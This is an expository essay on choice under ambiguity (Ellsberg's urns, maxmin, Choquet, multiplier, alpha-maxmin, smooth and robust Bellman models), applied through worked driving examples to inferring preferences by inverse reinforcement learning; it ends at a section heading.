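# Inferring preferences from a person who does not know the probabilities of events: maxmin and robust models of choice

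## What does it mean not to know the distribution of a disturbance?

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. Economists attempt it with bets and purchases, roboticists with recordings of people driving or moving an arm. It is difficult because the results of most actions depend partly on chance. A driver who stays well back from the car in front may dread a collision, or may think the car in front is likely to brake. To estimate how much the driver minds collisions, an observer has to assume something about how the driver treats the chance of braking, and if that assumption is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too. The assumption is hardest to get right when the driver does not know the chance either.

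### The setting

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, wrote this situation down for people who drove a simulated car behind an erratic leader. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the world is in a state $x_t$ (for two cars on a road, their positions and speeds). The person picks an action $u_t$, and then a disturbance $w_t$ occurs, which is an event outside the person's control, such as the leader braking. Together these fix the next state:

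$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t)$$

The disturbance comes from a finite list $w^{[1]}, \ldots, w^{[L]}$, and the $i$-th item has probability $p(i)$. The person in this model knows the function $f$ and the list, but not the probabilities $p$.

Not knowing the distribution of a disturbance is a fairly narrow sort of ignorance. The driver knows that the leader may brake and how braking would change the gap between the cars, but not how often the leader brakes. The model does not cover events the driver has never thought of, such as a mattress falling off the leader's roof.

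### Risk and ambiguity

Decision theorists call uncertainty *risk* when the person knows the probabilities, as with a fair die, and *ambiguity* when the person does not. The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, called measurable uncertainty "risk" and unmeasurable uncertainty simply "uncertainty". His distinction is not quite the modern one, though many writers credit him with it. As Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) explain in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, Knight was asking whether the world offers any basis for measuring a probability. He thought that people without such a basis would form an estimate anyway and act on it as they would on any other probability. An observer of the driver needs to know whether people really do this.

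The word "ambiguous" is used more loosely in robotics. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a person as "ambiguous about the true disturbance distribution", where a decision theorist would call the person's information ambiguous. Both descriptions refer to the same situation.

A person can dislike risk, ambiguity, or both. A bet that pays 100 dollars if a fair coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise, has an average payoff of 50 dollars. A risk-averse person would rather have 50 dollars for certain. An ambiguity-averse person prefers a bet with known odds to a comparable bet, for the same prize, whose odds are undisclosed. Someone who values the coin bet at 50 dollars and the bet with undisclosed odds at 40 is averse to ambiguity and neutral towards risk. If they value both bets at 40, they are averse to risk but not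 to ambiguity.

### Acting on a probability of one's own

Ignorance of the true probabilities need not make a person's choices hard to read. In the model of subjective expected utility, which the statistician Leonard Savage put on an axiomatic footing in 1954, a person who lacks the true probabilities uses their own. If an action leads to outcome $o_j$ whenever event $E_j$ happens, the person ranks it by

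$$W = \sum_j U(o_j)\,\mu(E_j)$$

where $U$ is a utility function over outcomes and $\mu$ is the person's subjective probability distribution over events. Attitudes to risk sit in $U$ and beliefs sit in $\mu$. Two people watching the same horse race can have quite different $\mu$, and neither is breaking any rule of the theory.

Savage derived such a $\mu$ from conditions on a person's choices rather than assuming it. The basic way to infer beliefs from choices is to offer a prize and ask which of two events the person would rather stake it on. The event they pick is the one they consider more likely. For this test to give consistent answers, the choices have to obey certain axioms, two of which Machina and Siniscalchi regard as central to the model. The first is that the event a person prefers to bet on should not change with the size of the prize. The second, the sure-thing principle, is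 that if two actions give the same result when some event happens, the choice between them should not depend on what that result is. If a person's choices satisfy these and a few further axioms, exactly one $\mu$ fits them.

If people behaved like this, the observer's problem would be manageable. A driver who has no idea how often the leader brakes would still assign a private probability to it, perhaps 0.5, and the observer would have one extra quantity to estimate.

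### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), described choices that no subjective probabilities can fit. Two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is red or black. Urn I contains an unknown number of red balls, anywhere from 0 to 100. Urn II contains exactly 50 of each colour. A bet names an urn and a colour, and pays 100 dollars if a ball drawn from that urn has that colour and nothing otherwise. Within either urn, people typically do not care which colour they bet on. But most people prefer betting on red from Urn II to betting on red from Urn I, and also prefer betting on black from Urn II to betting on black from Urn I.

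Suppose such a person does have a subjective probability $r$ that a ball from Urn I is red. Scale utility so that 100 dollars counts as 1 and nothing counts as 0. The argument then takes three lines:

- A bet on red is worth $r$ from Urn I and $1/2$ from Urn II, so preferring Urn II means $r < 1/2$.
- A bet on black is worth $1 - r$ from Urn I and $1/2$ from Urn II, so preferring Urn II means $1 - r < 1/2$, which is to say $r > 1/2$.
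- No number is both below and above one half.

The contradiction remains even if the person distrusts the count in Urn II and gives red there some other probability $q$. The two preferences then require $q > r$ and $1 - q > 1 - r$, which cannot both hold.

Within expected utility, risk aversion cannot explain the preference for Urn II on both colours. Risk aversion is represented by the curvature of $U$ over amounts of money, but these bets have only two prizes. Any $U$ that ranks 100 dollars above nothing can be rescaled so that the prizes have utilities 1 and 0, so its curvature does not affect the choice.

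Simple pessimism about outcomes doesn't produce it either. As Ellsberg points out, a person who looked only at the worst possible payoff would be indifferent among all these bets, since each can end in nothing. The urns differ in what the person knows about the probabilities, so an explanation has to start with that difference. In the abstract of the RAND Corporation version of the paper, Ellsberg suggests that many people don't expect the worst but act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates imply. The best-known way to formalize such caution is maxmin expected utility, which scores each action by its lowest expected utility over a set of distributions.

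A second example in the paper is closer to a driver's position, because the person knows something about the odds. One urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The first choice requires $P(\text{red}) > P(\text{black})$. The second requires $P(\text{black}) + P(\text{yellow}) > P(\text{red}) + P(\text{yellow})$, which simplifies to the opposite, $P(\text{black}) > P(\text{red})$. The pattern also violates the sure-thing principle, because yellow pays the same under both bets in each pair. The person can rule out every distribution over the three colours except the family $(1/3, \lambda, 2/3 - \lambda)$, with $\lambda$ anywhere from 0 to $2/3$. Similarly, a driver who has followed the leader for a minute can rule out "always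 brakes" and "never brakes", but still faces a range of possible braking probabilities.

Ellsberg therefore treats ambiguity as a matter of degree, which depends on how much information a person has, how reliable it is and whether it is consistent. Ambiguity can be high even when information is plentiful, if the evidence conflicts. His examples include the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent, and an erratic driver is a similar case. He also reports that when people can first draw a small sample from Urn I, and find one red ball and one black or two of each, they become a little less reluctant to bet on it but will still pay much less than they would for Urn II.

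One argument against choosing this way is that a person could toss a fair coin to decide which colour to back in Urn I. The chance of winning would then be $\tfrac{1}{2}r + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r) = \tfrac{1}{2}$ whatever the urn contains, the same as for Urn II. Ellsberg's questions rule this out because each fixes the colour in advance, and he concedes that people might choose differently if they could randomize. I think the coin argument bears on how people should choose, but an observer trying to infer preferences from actions has to model how they do choose.

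Ellsberg's 1961 paper is weak evidence about people in general. He gathered answers to hypothetical questions under what he calls "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", and several of his respondents were eminent decision theorists. Their answers also differed. Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to Savage's axioms, while a small minority of respondents preferred the unknown urn for both colours, which no single probability can fit either. The paper matters because a number of people, including Savage himself, broke the axioms, saw that they had, and stood by their choices after thinking it over. Their choices are hard to dismiss as mistakes, though it took later, controlled experiments to measure how common the pattern is.

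### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward or cost, and a program searches for actions that increase the reward or reduce the cost. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer records what a person did in each state and tries to infer the cost, assuming that the person was minimizing it. Typically the unknowns are the cost weights, which are numbers representing how much each feature of an outcome (a near collision, a long delay) matters to the person. The observer can compute what someone with any candidate weights would have done, then adjust the weights until the computed actions resemble the recorded ones. As Singh and colleagues note, estimating the person's underlying preferences, rather than merely copying their actions, also lets the observer make predictions for situations that were never recorded.

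Computing what someone would have done requires probabilities for the disturbances. According to Singh and colleagues, the prevalent assumption is that people minimize expected cost, and Chen and colleagues add that the expectation is usually taken over one fixed distribution. An observer with a log of the leader's behaviour can count how often it brakes and use that frequency as the probability, but the driver has not seen the log. If the driver acts on anything other than the observer's figure, the observer can account for the difference only by changing the cost weights, which are what the observer is trying to measure.

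### Two driving tasks

An invented example, small enough to work by hand, makes it possible to follow this error exactly. A driver chooses a gap $u$ behind a leading car, from 0 (right on its bumper) to 1 (as far back as the road allows). The leader then either brakes, with true probability 0.3, or holds its speed. The driver knows that these are the two possibilities and knows what each would cost, but does not know the 0.3. There are two versions of the task:

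| | Leader holds speed | Leader brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | $u^2$ | $1 + k(1-u)^2$ |
| Task B | $5 + u^2$ | $k(1-u)^2$ |

The term $u^2$ is the loss from lagging behind when there was no need to. The term $k(1-u)^2$ is the loss from being too close when the leader brakes, and the collision weight $k > 0$ is how much this matters to the driver. The observer sees the gap and wants to find $k$. Both terms are the same in the two tasks. The added constants are losses that the gap doesn't affect. Task A adds a delay of 1 whenever the leader brakes, and task B adds a loss of 5 whenever the leader doesn't brake, perhaps because the driver then misses an exit.

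In task A, braking by the leader is the worse event for the driver. It costs at least 1 at any gap, while a leader that holds its speed costs at most 1, and the two costs are equal only at the widest gap, $u = 1$. In task B, holding speed is the worse event at every gap if the collision weight $k$ is below 5, because holding speed costs at least 5 and braking costs at most $k$. With $k = 4$ and a gap of one half, for example, the costs in task A are 0.25 if the leader holds its speed and 2 if it brakes, while in task B they are 5.25 and 1. At $k = 10$, braking is the worse event in task B for gaps below about 0.29.

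## How do maxmin and related models describe a choice without known probabilities?

A driver who cannot name the probability that the car ahead will brake may still give a range. Such ranges are common where the evidence conflicts. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) looked up one 70-year-old smoker's risk of heart disease on five online calculators and got ten-year probabilities from 25 to 53 per cent. The smoker could pick one of these figures and act on it, as in subjective expected utility, but it would be hard to justify that figure over another. Maxmin expected utility models someone who keeps the whole range and judges each action by the probability in it that is least favourable to that action.

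### The maxmin rule

Suppose that an act $f$ leads to outcome $f(s)$ if event $s$ happens, and that $U$ is a utility function as before. The person has a set of priors $\mathcal{P}$ instead of a single distribution, and ranks acts by

$$V(f) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_s p(s)\,U(f(s))$$

With costs instead of utilities, the person picks the act whose highest expected cost over $\mathcal{P}$ is lowest. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended a rule of this kind in 1950 for problems without an available prior. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) worked out exactly which patterns of choice the rule produces. Economists usually cite the paper as 1989, the year a journal published it.

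The rule fits the choices in Ellsberg's two-urn example. Suppose the person acts as if the share of red balls in Urn I lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet on red from that urn is then worth 0.4, if the prize counts as 1. A bet on black is also worth 0.4, because black is least likely when the share of red is 0.6. Either bet from Urn II is worth 0.5. The person can therefore prefer Urn II for both colours without contradiction, because they use a different worst-case prior for each bet on Urn I.

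### Why a taste for hedging leads to a minimum

Gilboa and Schmeidler state six axioms. Four are routine: the person can rank all acts consistently, small changes in an act don't cause jumps in the ranking, an act that turns out at least as well as another whatever happens is ranked at least as high, and the person is not indifferent among all acts. The other two replace the independence axiom of expected utility, which in their framework is the counterpart of Savage's sure-thing principle.

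The independence axiom requires that if a person prefers $f$ to $g$, they also prefer a mixture of $f$ and any third act $h$ to the same mixture of $g$ and $h$. In a half-and-half mixture of two acts, a fair coin decides which act determines the outcome, whichever event happens. A person who dislikes ambiguity can have a good reason to violate this axiom. The person above values a bet on red from Urn I at 0.4, so they prefer a 42 per cent chance of the prize from a fair wheel. If each option is mixed half and half with a bet on black from Urn I, the mixture with the red bet gives a 50 per cent chance of the prize whatever the urn contains, so it is worth 0.5. The mixture with the wheel is worth only $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.42) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4) = 0.41$. The preference reverses because the bet on black hedges the bet on red but not the wheel.

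*Certainty independence* keeps the requirement only where $h$ is a constant act, one whose result doesn't depend on the event. Mixing in a constant act provides no hedge, so it gives a person no reason to change their preference. The second replacement, *uncertainty aversion*, concerns hedging and requires that a person who is indifferent between $f$ and $g$ like any mixture of the two at least as much as either. A person who accepts this is willing to use the coin toss that Ellsberg's questions excluded.

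The proof that these conditions yield a minimum over probability distributions goes roughly as follows. Let $x$ be the list of utilities that an act gives in the various events, and let $I(x)$ be the sure utility that the person finds exactly as good as the act.

1. Certainty independence implies that $I(x + c) = I(x) + c$ for any constant $c$, and that $I(\lambda x) = \lambda I(x)$ for any positive $\lambda$.
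2. Uncertainty aversion then implies $I(x + y) \ge I(x) + I(y)$. A combination is worth at least the sum of its parts, and more if the parts hedge each other.
3. A function with these properties is concave. For every $x$ there is a linear function that equals $I$ at $x$ and is nowhere below it.
4. Because the person never ranks a better list of utilities lower, and because $I$ of a constant is that constant, the coefficients of each such linear function are non-negative and sum to 1. They are therefore probabilities, and the linear function is an expected utility.
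5. Collect all these distributions. One of them gives exactly $I(x)$ and none gives less, so $I(x)$ is the lowest expected utility over the collection.

If hedging never had any value, the inequality in step 2 would be an equality, one linear function would work for every $x$, and the person would have a single prior. The set contains more than one prior because the person sometimes values hedging. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that only one closed, convex set of priors fits a given ranking of acts, provided the person isn't indifferent among all of them. An observer who saw enough choices could therefore, in principle, recover the set.

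### Maxmin in the two driving tasks

Set the collision weight $k$ to 1 and let $p$ be the probability that the leader brakes. The expected costs of a gap $u$ then simplify to

$$\text{task A: } u^2 + 2p(1-u) \qquad\qquad \text{task B: } 5 + u^2 - 2p(2+u)$$

For any fixed $p$, the best gap in both tasks is $u = p$. A risk-neutral driver who believes the probability is 0.3 therefore chooses a gap of 0.3 in both, and the added delay and the missed exit do not affect that choice.

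Now suppose the driver has a set of priors in which the probability of braking runs from 0 to 0.6. In task A the expected cost rises with $p$ at every gap below 1, so the worst-case prior is 0.6 and the driver chooses a gap of 0.6. The expected cost at that gap is at most 0.84, whereas at a gap of 0.3 it could reach 0.93. In task B the expected cost falls as $p$ rises, so the worst-case prior is 0. Under that prior the leader never brakes, so the driver chooses a gap of 0.

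So the same driver, with the same dislike of collisions and the same information, keeps a wide gap in one task and no gap in the other. The constants now matter because they determine which event is worse, and therefore which prior the driver guards against.

Without the constants, the driver can hedge. The cost is then $u^2$ if the leader holds its speed and $(1-u)^2$ if it brakes, so at a gap of one half the cost is 0.25 either way. The driver has a reason to drop back at any smaller gap, where braking is the worse event, and to close up at any larger gap, where holding speed is worse. A maxmin driver chooses exactly one half whether the priors run from 0 to 0.6 or from 0.4 to 0.9. An observer who saw that gap could tell only that the set of priors contains 0.5.

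### Coherent risk measures

Roboticists took the same formula from finance. A coherent risk measure is a rule $\rho$ that turns an uncertain cost $Z$ into a single score and obeys four axioms, which Singh and colleagues adopt from Artzner and co-authors (1999):

- monotonicity: if $Z$ never exceeds $Z'$, then $\rho(Z) \le \rho(Z')$;
- translation invariance: $\rho(Z + a) = \rho(Z) + a$ for a sure cost $a$;
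- positive homogeneity: $\rho(\lambda Z) = \lambda \rho(Z)$ for $\lambda \ge 0$;
- subadditivity: $\rho(Z + Z') \le \rho(Z) + \rho(Z')$.

The representation theorem covers a finite list of disturbances with probabilities $p(i)$. A rule $\rho$ is coherent if and only if there is a compact, convex set $\mathcal{B}$ of reweightings $\zeta$ such that

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{\zeta \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_i p(i)\,\zeta(i)\,Z(i)$$

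Each $\zeta$ is non-negative and satisfies $\sum_i p(i)\zeta(i) = 1$, so the products $q(i) = p(i)\zeta(i)$ form a probability distribution. These distributions make up the risk envelope.

If utility is the negative of cost, then minimizing $\rho$ is the same as maximizing the lowest expected utility over the risk envelope. The axioms of translation invariance and positive homogeneity correspond to step 1 of the argument above, and subadditivity corresponds to step 2 with the sign reversed. In finance, subadditivity expresses the view that diversifying should not add to risk, which amounts to a taste for hedging.

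Gilboa and Schmeidler derive both the utility function and the set of probability distributions from choices, while a coherent risk measure takes numerical costs as given. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer is trying to infer those costs. The formula also does not show whether the person knows the probabilities, since CVaR, the average cost over the worst fraction of cases under known probabilities, is a coherent risk measure too.

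### Choquet expected utility

Choquet expected utility, which Schmeidler also published in 1989, represents caution without a set of priors. The person attaches to each event a weight $v$, called a capacity. The impossible event has weight 0, the certain event has weight 1, and a larger event never has a smaller weight, but weights need not add up. Red and black in Urn I might each get 0.4. To evaluate an act, list its outcomes from best to worst as $o_1, \ldots, o_n$, with $E_i$ the event that leads to $o_i$, and compute

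$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U(o_i)\,\bigl[v(E_1 \cup \dots \cup E_i) - v(E_1 \cup \dots \cup E_{i-1})\bigr]$$

The best outcome gets the weight of its own event, and the worst gets the rest. For the driver, let $v(\text{brakes}) = 0$ and $v(\text{holds}) = 0.4$. In task A, holding speed is the better event and gets 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for braking. In task B, braking is the better event and gets 0, so holding speed gets all the weight. The gaps are again 0.6 and 0.

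This agreement follows from a general result of Schmeidler's, which Gilboa and Schmeidler restate. If the capacity is convex, meaning that $v(A \cup B) + v(A \cap B) \ge v(A) + v(B)$ for all events, then the Choquet value equals the lowest expected utility over all distributions that give every event at least its weight under $v$. With only two events, every range of priors corresponds to a convex capacity. With three or more, some sets of priors can't be reproduced by any capacity. Choquet expected utility also allows capacities that aren't convex. Epstein (1999) accordingly treats the two models as closely related, with neither containing the other. For example, a capacity that gives 0.6 to red and 0.6 to black describes the small minority of Ellsberg's respondents who preferred the unknown urn for both colours, which maxmin cannot do.

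### Penalties instead of a boundary

The set of priors in the maxmin model has a hard edge. The driver above takes a braking probability of 0.6 fully into account and ignores 0.61. The macroeconomists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent wanted a model of someone who has a best guess and doesn't quite trust it. Their multiplier preferences (2001), as Strzalecki (2008), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, writes them, rank acts by

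$$V(f) = \min_{p} \Bigl\{ \sum_s p(s)\,U(f(s)) + \theta\, R(p \,\|\, q) \Bigr\}, \qquad R(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s) \log \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

Here $q$ is the reference distribution, and the minimum runs over all distributions $p$. The relative entropy $R$ is zero when $p$ equals $q$ and grows as they diverge. It is as if an opponent chose $p$ to lower the person's expected utility but faced a penalty, scaled by $\theta$, for moving away from $q$. A high $\theta$ means that the person trusts the reference distribution, and as $\theta$ goes to infinity they maximize expected utility under $q$.

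With costs $C(s)$ in place of utilities, the opponent's best choice is to tilt the reference distribution towards the expensive events:

$$p^*(s) = \frac{q(s)\,e^{C(s)/\theta}}{\sum_{s'} q(s')\,e^{C(s')/\theta}}$$

Take task A with $k = 1$ and a gap of 0.6. The cost is 0.36 if the leader holds its speed and 1.16 if it brakes. With a reference probability of 0.3 for braking and $\theta = 1$, the tilted probability is

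$$\frac{0.3\,e^{1.16}}{0.3\,e^{1.16} + 0.7\,e^{0.36}} \approx \frac{0.957}{1.960} \approx 0.49$$

At the reference probability, the expected cost is 0.60. Tilting the probability to 0.49 raises the expected cost to 0.75 and incurs a penalty of 0.08, for a net of 0.67. Tilting it further to 0.6 would raise the expected cost to 0.84, but the penalty would grow to 0.19 and the net would fall to 0.65, so the opponent stops at 0.49.

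The tilt depends on the gap, so a gap is optimal when it equals the tilted probability that it produces. In task A the optimal gap is about 0.53. In task B the loss from holding speed is at least 4 higher than the loss from braking, so the tilt away from braking is severe and the driver chooses a gap of about 0.01. With $\theta = 10$ the gaps are 0.33 in task A and 0.22 in task B, much closer to the 0.3 chosen by a driver who trusts the reference.

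Strzalecki points out that two valuations are enough to measure $\theta$ once the form of the utility function is settled. The person in the earlier example values a bet on a fair coin at 50 dollars and a bet with undisclosed odds at 40. If their reference probability is one half, their $\theta$ is about 1.2 on a scale where 100 dollars counts as 1. The coin bet is needed because, without a bet on known odds, the same formula also describes someone who is simply more averse to risk.

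Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, generalized the penalty. Their variational preferences rank acts by

$$V(f) = \min_{p} \Bigl\{ \sum_s p(s)\,U(f(s)) + c(p) \Bigr\}$$

where $c$ can be any convex function that meets mild technical conditions. If $c$ is zero inside a set and infinite outside it, this is maxmin, and if $c = \theta R$, it is the multiplier model. Strzalecki notes that the class even includes the mean-variance preferences of portfolio theory.

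The more general model gives up the part of certainty independence that keeps choices the same when all stakes are rescaled. If every cost in task A is divided by ten, a maxmin driver still chooses 0.6, because the worst-case prior and the best response to it don't change. The multiplier driver with $\theta = 1$ moves from 0.53 to 0.33, because smaller stakes give the imagined opponent less reason to distort the probabilities. An observer could therefore tell these two drivers apart by varying the stakes while keeping the events the same.

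### Belief and caution in a set of priors

Suppose an observer has established that a driver acts on priors from 0 to 0.6. This range summarizes the driver's choices, which are all the axioms concern, so it may not be the range the driver thinks possible. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, note that a larger set can reflect either less information or more aversion to ambiguity. Two drivers could therefore act on the same range even if one has watched the leader for ten seconds and the other, who is more anxious, has watched for ten minutes.

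The usual definition of ambiguity aversion doesn't separate a person's temperament from their lack of information. It counts one person as more ambiguity-averse than another if they choose the constant act over an uncertain one whenever the other person would. Curello and Sinander (2020), in *The preference lattice*, show for a broad class of maxmin models that enlarging the set of probabilities makes a person more ambiguity-averse in this sense. A driver who has less information, and therefore a larger set, counts as more averse than another driver with the same temperament.

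Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, describe a practical problem with the maxmin model. An economist may want to know how a contract should change if the employee becomes more ambiguity-averse while both sides keep the same information. In the maxmin model, it is unclear which change to the set of probability distributions would represent this. If the set represented only beliefs, everyone would have the same, most extreme attitude to ambiguity, because they would all judge each option only by the worst distribution they consider possible.

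Alpha-maxmin adds a parameter for attitude. In the notation of Klibanoff and colleagues, $\alpha$ is the weight on the best case:

$$V(f) = \alpha \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_s p(s)\,U(f(s)) + (1-\alpha) \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_s p(s)\,U(f(s))$$

The set of priors now represents belief, and $\alpha$ represents attitude to ambiguity. For example, a driver has priors from 0 to 0.6 and $\alpha = 0.25$. In task A the worst prior is 0.6 and the best is 0, so the driver acts as if the probability of braking were $0.75 \times 0.6 = 0.45$. In task B the worst and best priors are reversed, so the driver acts as if it were $0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.15$. But a plain maxmin driver with priors from 0.15 to 0.45 would choose the same two gaps. If the first driver had $\alpha = 0.5$ instead, both gaps would be 0.3, the same as for someone who believes the probability is 0.3 and is indifferent to ambiguity.

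The formula separates belief from attitude only if the observer already knows one of them. This is possible in a laboratory, where the experimenter can announce a range of probabilities, but nobody announces a range for the braking of a car. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, for example, the announced composition puts the probability of black between 0 and $2/3$. If the person finds a bet on black as good as a known chance of $1/4$, and takes the announced range at face value, then $\alpha \times 2/3 = 1/4$ and $\alpha$ is $3/8$.

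Alpha-maxmin also depends only on an act's lowest and highest expected utilities. Klibanoff and colleagues give an example with four events and four possible distributions, each of which gives one event probability 0.7 and the others 0.1. Act $f$ yields utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the four events, and act $g$ yields 1, 1, 4 and 4. The expected utilities under the four distributions are 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 and 3.4 for $f$, and 1.6, 1.6, 3.4 and 3.4 for $g$. The lowest and highest values are the same for both acts, so alpha-maxmin ranks the acts equally for every $\alpha$. But the expected utility of $f$ depends less on which distribution is right, so one would expect a person who dislikes ambiguity to prefer $f$.

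### The smooth model

The smooth model, which appeared in print as Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), makes use of all the distributions. The person has a belief $\mu$ about which distribution $\pi$ is the right one, and ranks acts by

$$V(f) = \sum_{\pi} \mu(\pi)\; \varphi\Bigl( \sum_s \pi(s)\,U(f(s)) \Bigr)$$

The inner sum is the expected utility of the act if $\pi$ is correct. The function $\varphi$ transforms each of these expected utilities before the person averages them. A concave $\varphi$ penalizes spread among them, just as a concave $U$ penalizes spread among outcomes. $U$ represents the person's attitude to risk, $\varphi$ their attitude to ambiguity, and $\mu$ their beliefs. If $\varphi$ is a straight line, the person behaves as if they had a single prior, the average of the $\pi$'s. As the curvature of $\varphi$ increases without limit, the ranking approaches maxmin over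 the distributions that are possible under $\mu$.

Suppose the driver thinks it equally likely that the braking probability is 0 or 0.6, and let $\varphi(x) = -e^{-ax}$, where $a$ measures ambiguity aversion. For $a = 0$, we take $\varphi$ to be a straight line, and the gap is 0.3 in both tasks. With $a = 1$, the gaps are about 0.40 in task A and 0.05 in task B. With $a = 5$, they are 0.56 and practically 0. Only the attitude to ambiguity changes while the belief stays the same, a comparison the maxmin model doesn't allow.

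Klibanoff and colleagues do a similar exercise for an investor dividing a dollar between two assets. One returns 1.15 dollars for certain. The other returns either 2 dollars or 1, and the investor thinks the chance of 2 dollars is equally likely to be one quarter or three quarters. With risk aversion and beliefs held fixed, the investor puts 13 per cent in the safe asset if they are neutral towards ambiguity, 34 per cent if their coefficient of ambiguity aversion is 20, and 68 per cent if it is 200.

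For the driving tasks with $k = 1$, the models compare as follows:

| Driver | Gap in task A | Gap in task B |
|---|---|---|
| Single belief of 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Maxmin, priors from 0 to 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Choquet, weights 0 (brakes) and 0.4 (holds) | 0.60 | 0 |
| Alpha-maxmin, priors from 0 to 0.6, $\alpha = 0.25$ | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Multiplier, reference 0.3, $\theta = 1$ | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Smooth, 0 or 0.6 equally likely, $a = 1$ | 0.40 | 0.05 |

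Every ambiguity-averse driver in the table widens the gap in task A and narrows it in task B. Each pair of gaps would also fit a plain maxmin driver whose priors run from the gap in task B to the gap in task A. An observer who saw only these two choices could tell that the driver was guarding against the worse event, but not which model was right or how much of the caution came from ignorance.

To separate belief from attitude in the smooth model, Klibanoff and colleagues assume that the person also has preferences over bets on which distribution is correct. If the person is more cautious about those bets than about lotteries with known odds, $\varphi$ is concave. The bets need not mention distributions. If several experts disagree about a business venture, the person could bet that a particular one will turn out to be the best informed. On the road, the counterpart might be a bet on whether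 the leader is drunk or merely distracted, but recordings of people driving contain no such bets. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) derives the smooth model from preferences over ordinary acts alone, with particular attention to the case in which the person believes that enough data would reveal the true distribution.

Nehring (2016) argues that formal inference from behaviour cannot establish anything beyond behaviour, and that in models that start from preferences, ambiguity aversion tends to obscure ambiguity itself. A set of priors recovered from the driver's gaps is therefore a sound basis for predicting other gaps under the same model. But an observer needs separate evidence, such as knowledge of what the driver has seen or been told, to treat the set as a record of what the driver believes about the leader.

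## How does such a person plan when disturbances recur?

A driver behind an erratic leader repeatedly faces the chance that the leader will brake. If the driver acts on a set of priors, an observer needs to know how the worst case at one moment relates to the worst case at the next. The driver might believe that the leader's braking probability is unknown but stays the same for the whole drive, or might guard against a probability that can change at every moment. Drivers with these different beliefs can plan differently even if they act on the same range of probabilities at any single step.

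### Two steps of braking

Suppose the range is again 0 to 0.6 and the leader has two chances to brake. The driver is heading for a traffic light and will hit a red light only if the leader brakes exactly once. The driver wants to know how likely a red light is in the worst case.

With one fixed probability $p$, the chance of exactly one braking is $2p(1-p)$. This is highest at $p = 0.5$, which lies within the range, so the worst-case chance is 0.5.

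A driver who guards against the worst probability afresh at each step, whatever happened before, has to work backwards:

- If the leader braked at the first step, the light will be red unless it brakes again. The worst probability of a second braking is 0, which makes a red light certain.
- If the leader did not brake at the first step, the light will be red only if it brakes now. The worst probability is 0.6.
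- At the first step, the chance of a red light is therefore $p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0.6 = 0.6 + 0.4p$. This is highest at $p = 0.6$, where it equals 0.84.

If the probability can differ between the two steps but cannot depend on what happened at the first, the worst case is 0.6. Most of the rise from 0.5 to 0.84 therefore comes from letting the second probability depend on the first event.

The figure of 0.84 depends on an assumption called *rectangularity*. A set of distributions over whole sequences of events is rectangular if it contains every combination of a first-step prior with later priors, including combinations in which the later priors depend on what happened first.

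### The robust Bellman equation

Rectangularity lets a person plan one step at a time. The standard setting is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends on the current state, the action and chance, but not on earlier history. If the probabilities are known, the Bellman equation gives the lowest expected cost from each state onwards, starting from the last step and working back. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, extended it to sets of distributions. In the notation of the driving problem, with $c$ for the cost of a step, their equation becomes

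$$v_t(x) = \min_u \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_i p(i)\Bigl[c(x,u,w^{[i]}) + v_{t+1}\bigl(f(x,u,w^{[i]})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The set $\mathcal{P}$ may also vary with the state and the action. The worst case over a whole sequence is a maximum over the first prior and all later priors together. The key step in Iyengar's proof is to move the maximum over the later priors inside the expectation, where it equals $v_{t+1}$. This is valid if the first prior does not restrict the later ones, but not if one unknown number links the time steps.

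The robust method needs modest extra computation, taking a little under twice as long as the ordinary one in Iyengar's trials with 500 states. Nilim and El Ghaoui use the term stationary uncertainty for a distribution that is fixed but unknown. The problem then seems hard to solve, so they solve the rectangular version and use its value as an upper bound on the cost. Russel (2019), in *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning*, reports that robust planning without rectangularity is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as problems grow.

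The two assumptions often give the same worst case. If every braking adds the same loss, the driver cares about the expected number of brakings, which is at worst 1.2 over two steps under either assumption. Iyengar proves a related result for endless problems with discounted rewards. If the person follows one fixed rule from states to actions, an imagined opponent who must keep the same distribution each time a state and action recur can do as much damage as one who chooses afresh. But this opponent may still use different distributions in different states. In the traffic-light example, "has braked once" and "has not braked" are different states, so this restriction would not reduce 0.84 to 0.5. That reduction requires the driver to believe that one braking probability applies in both states.

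Which assumption is reasonable depends on how quickly conditions change. Iyengar contrasts road traffic, where delays may well have changed by the time a traveller returns to the same junction, with data networks, where data returns so quickly that the unknown delays may still be the same.

### Plans that a person later wants to change

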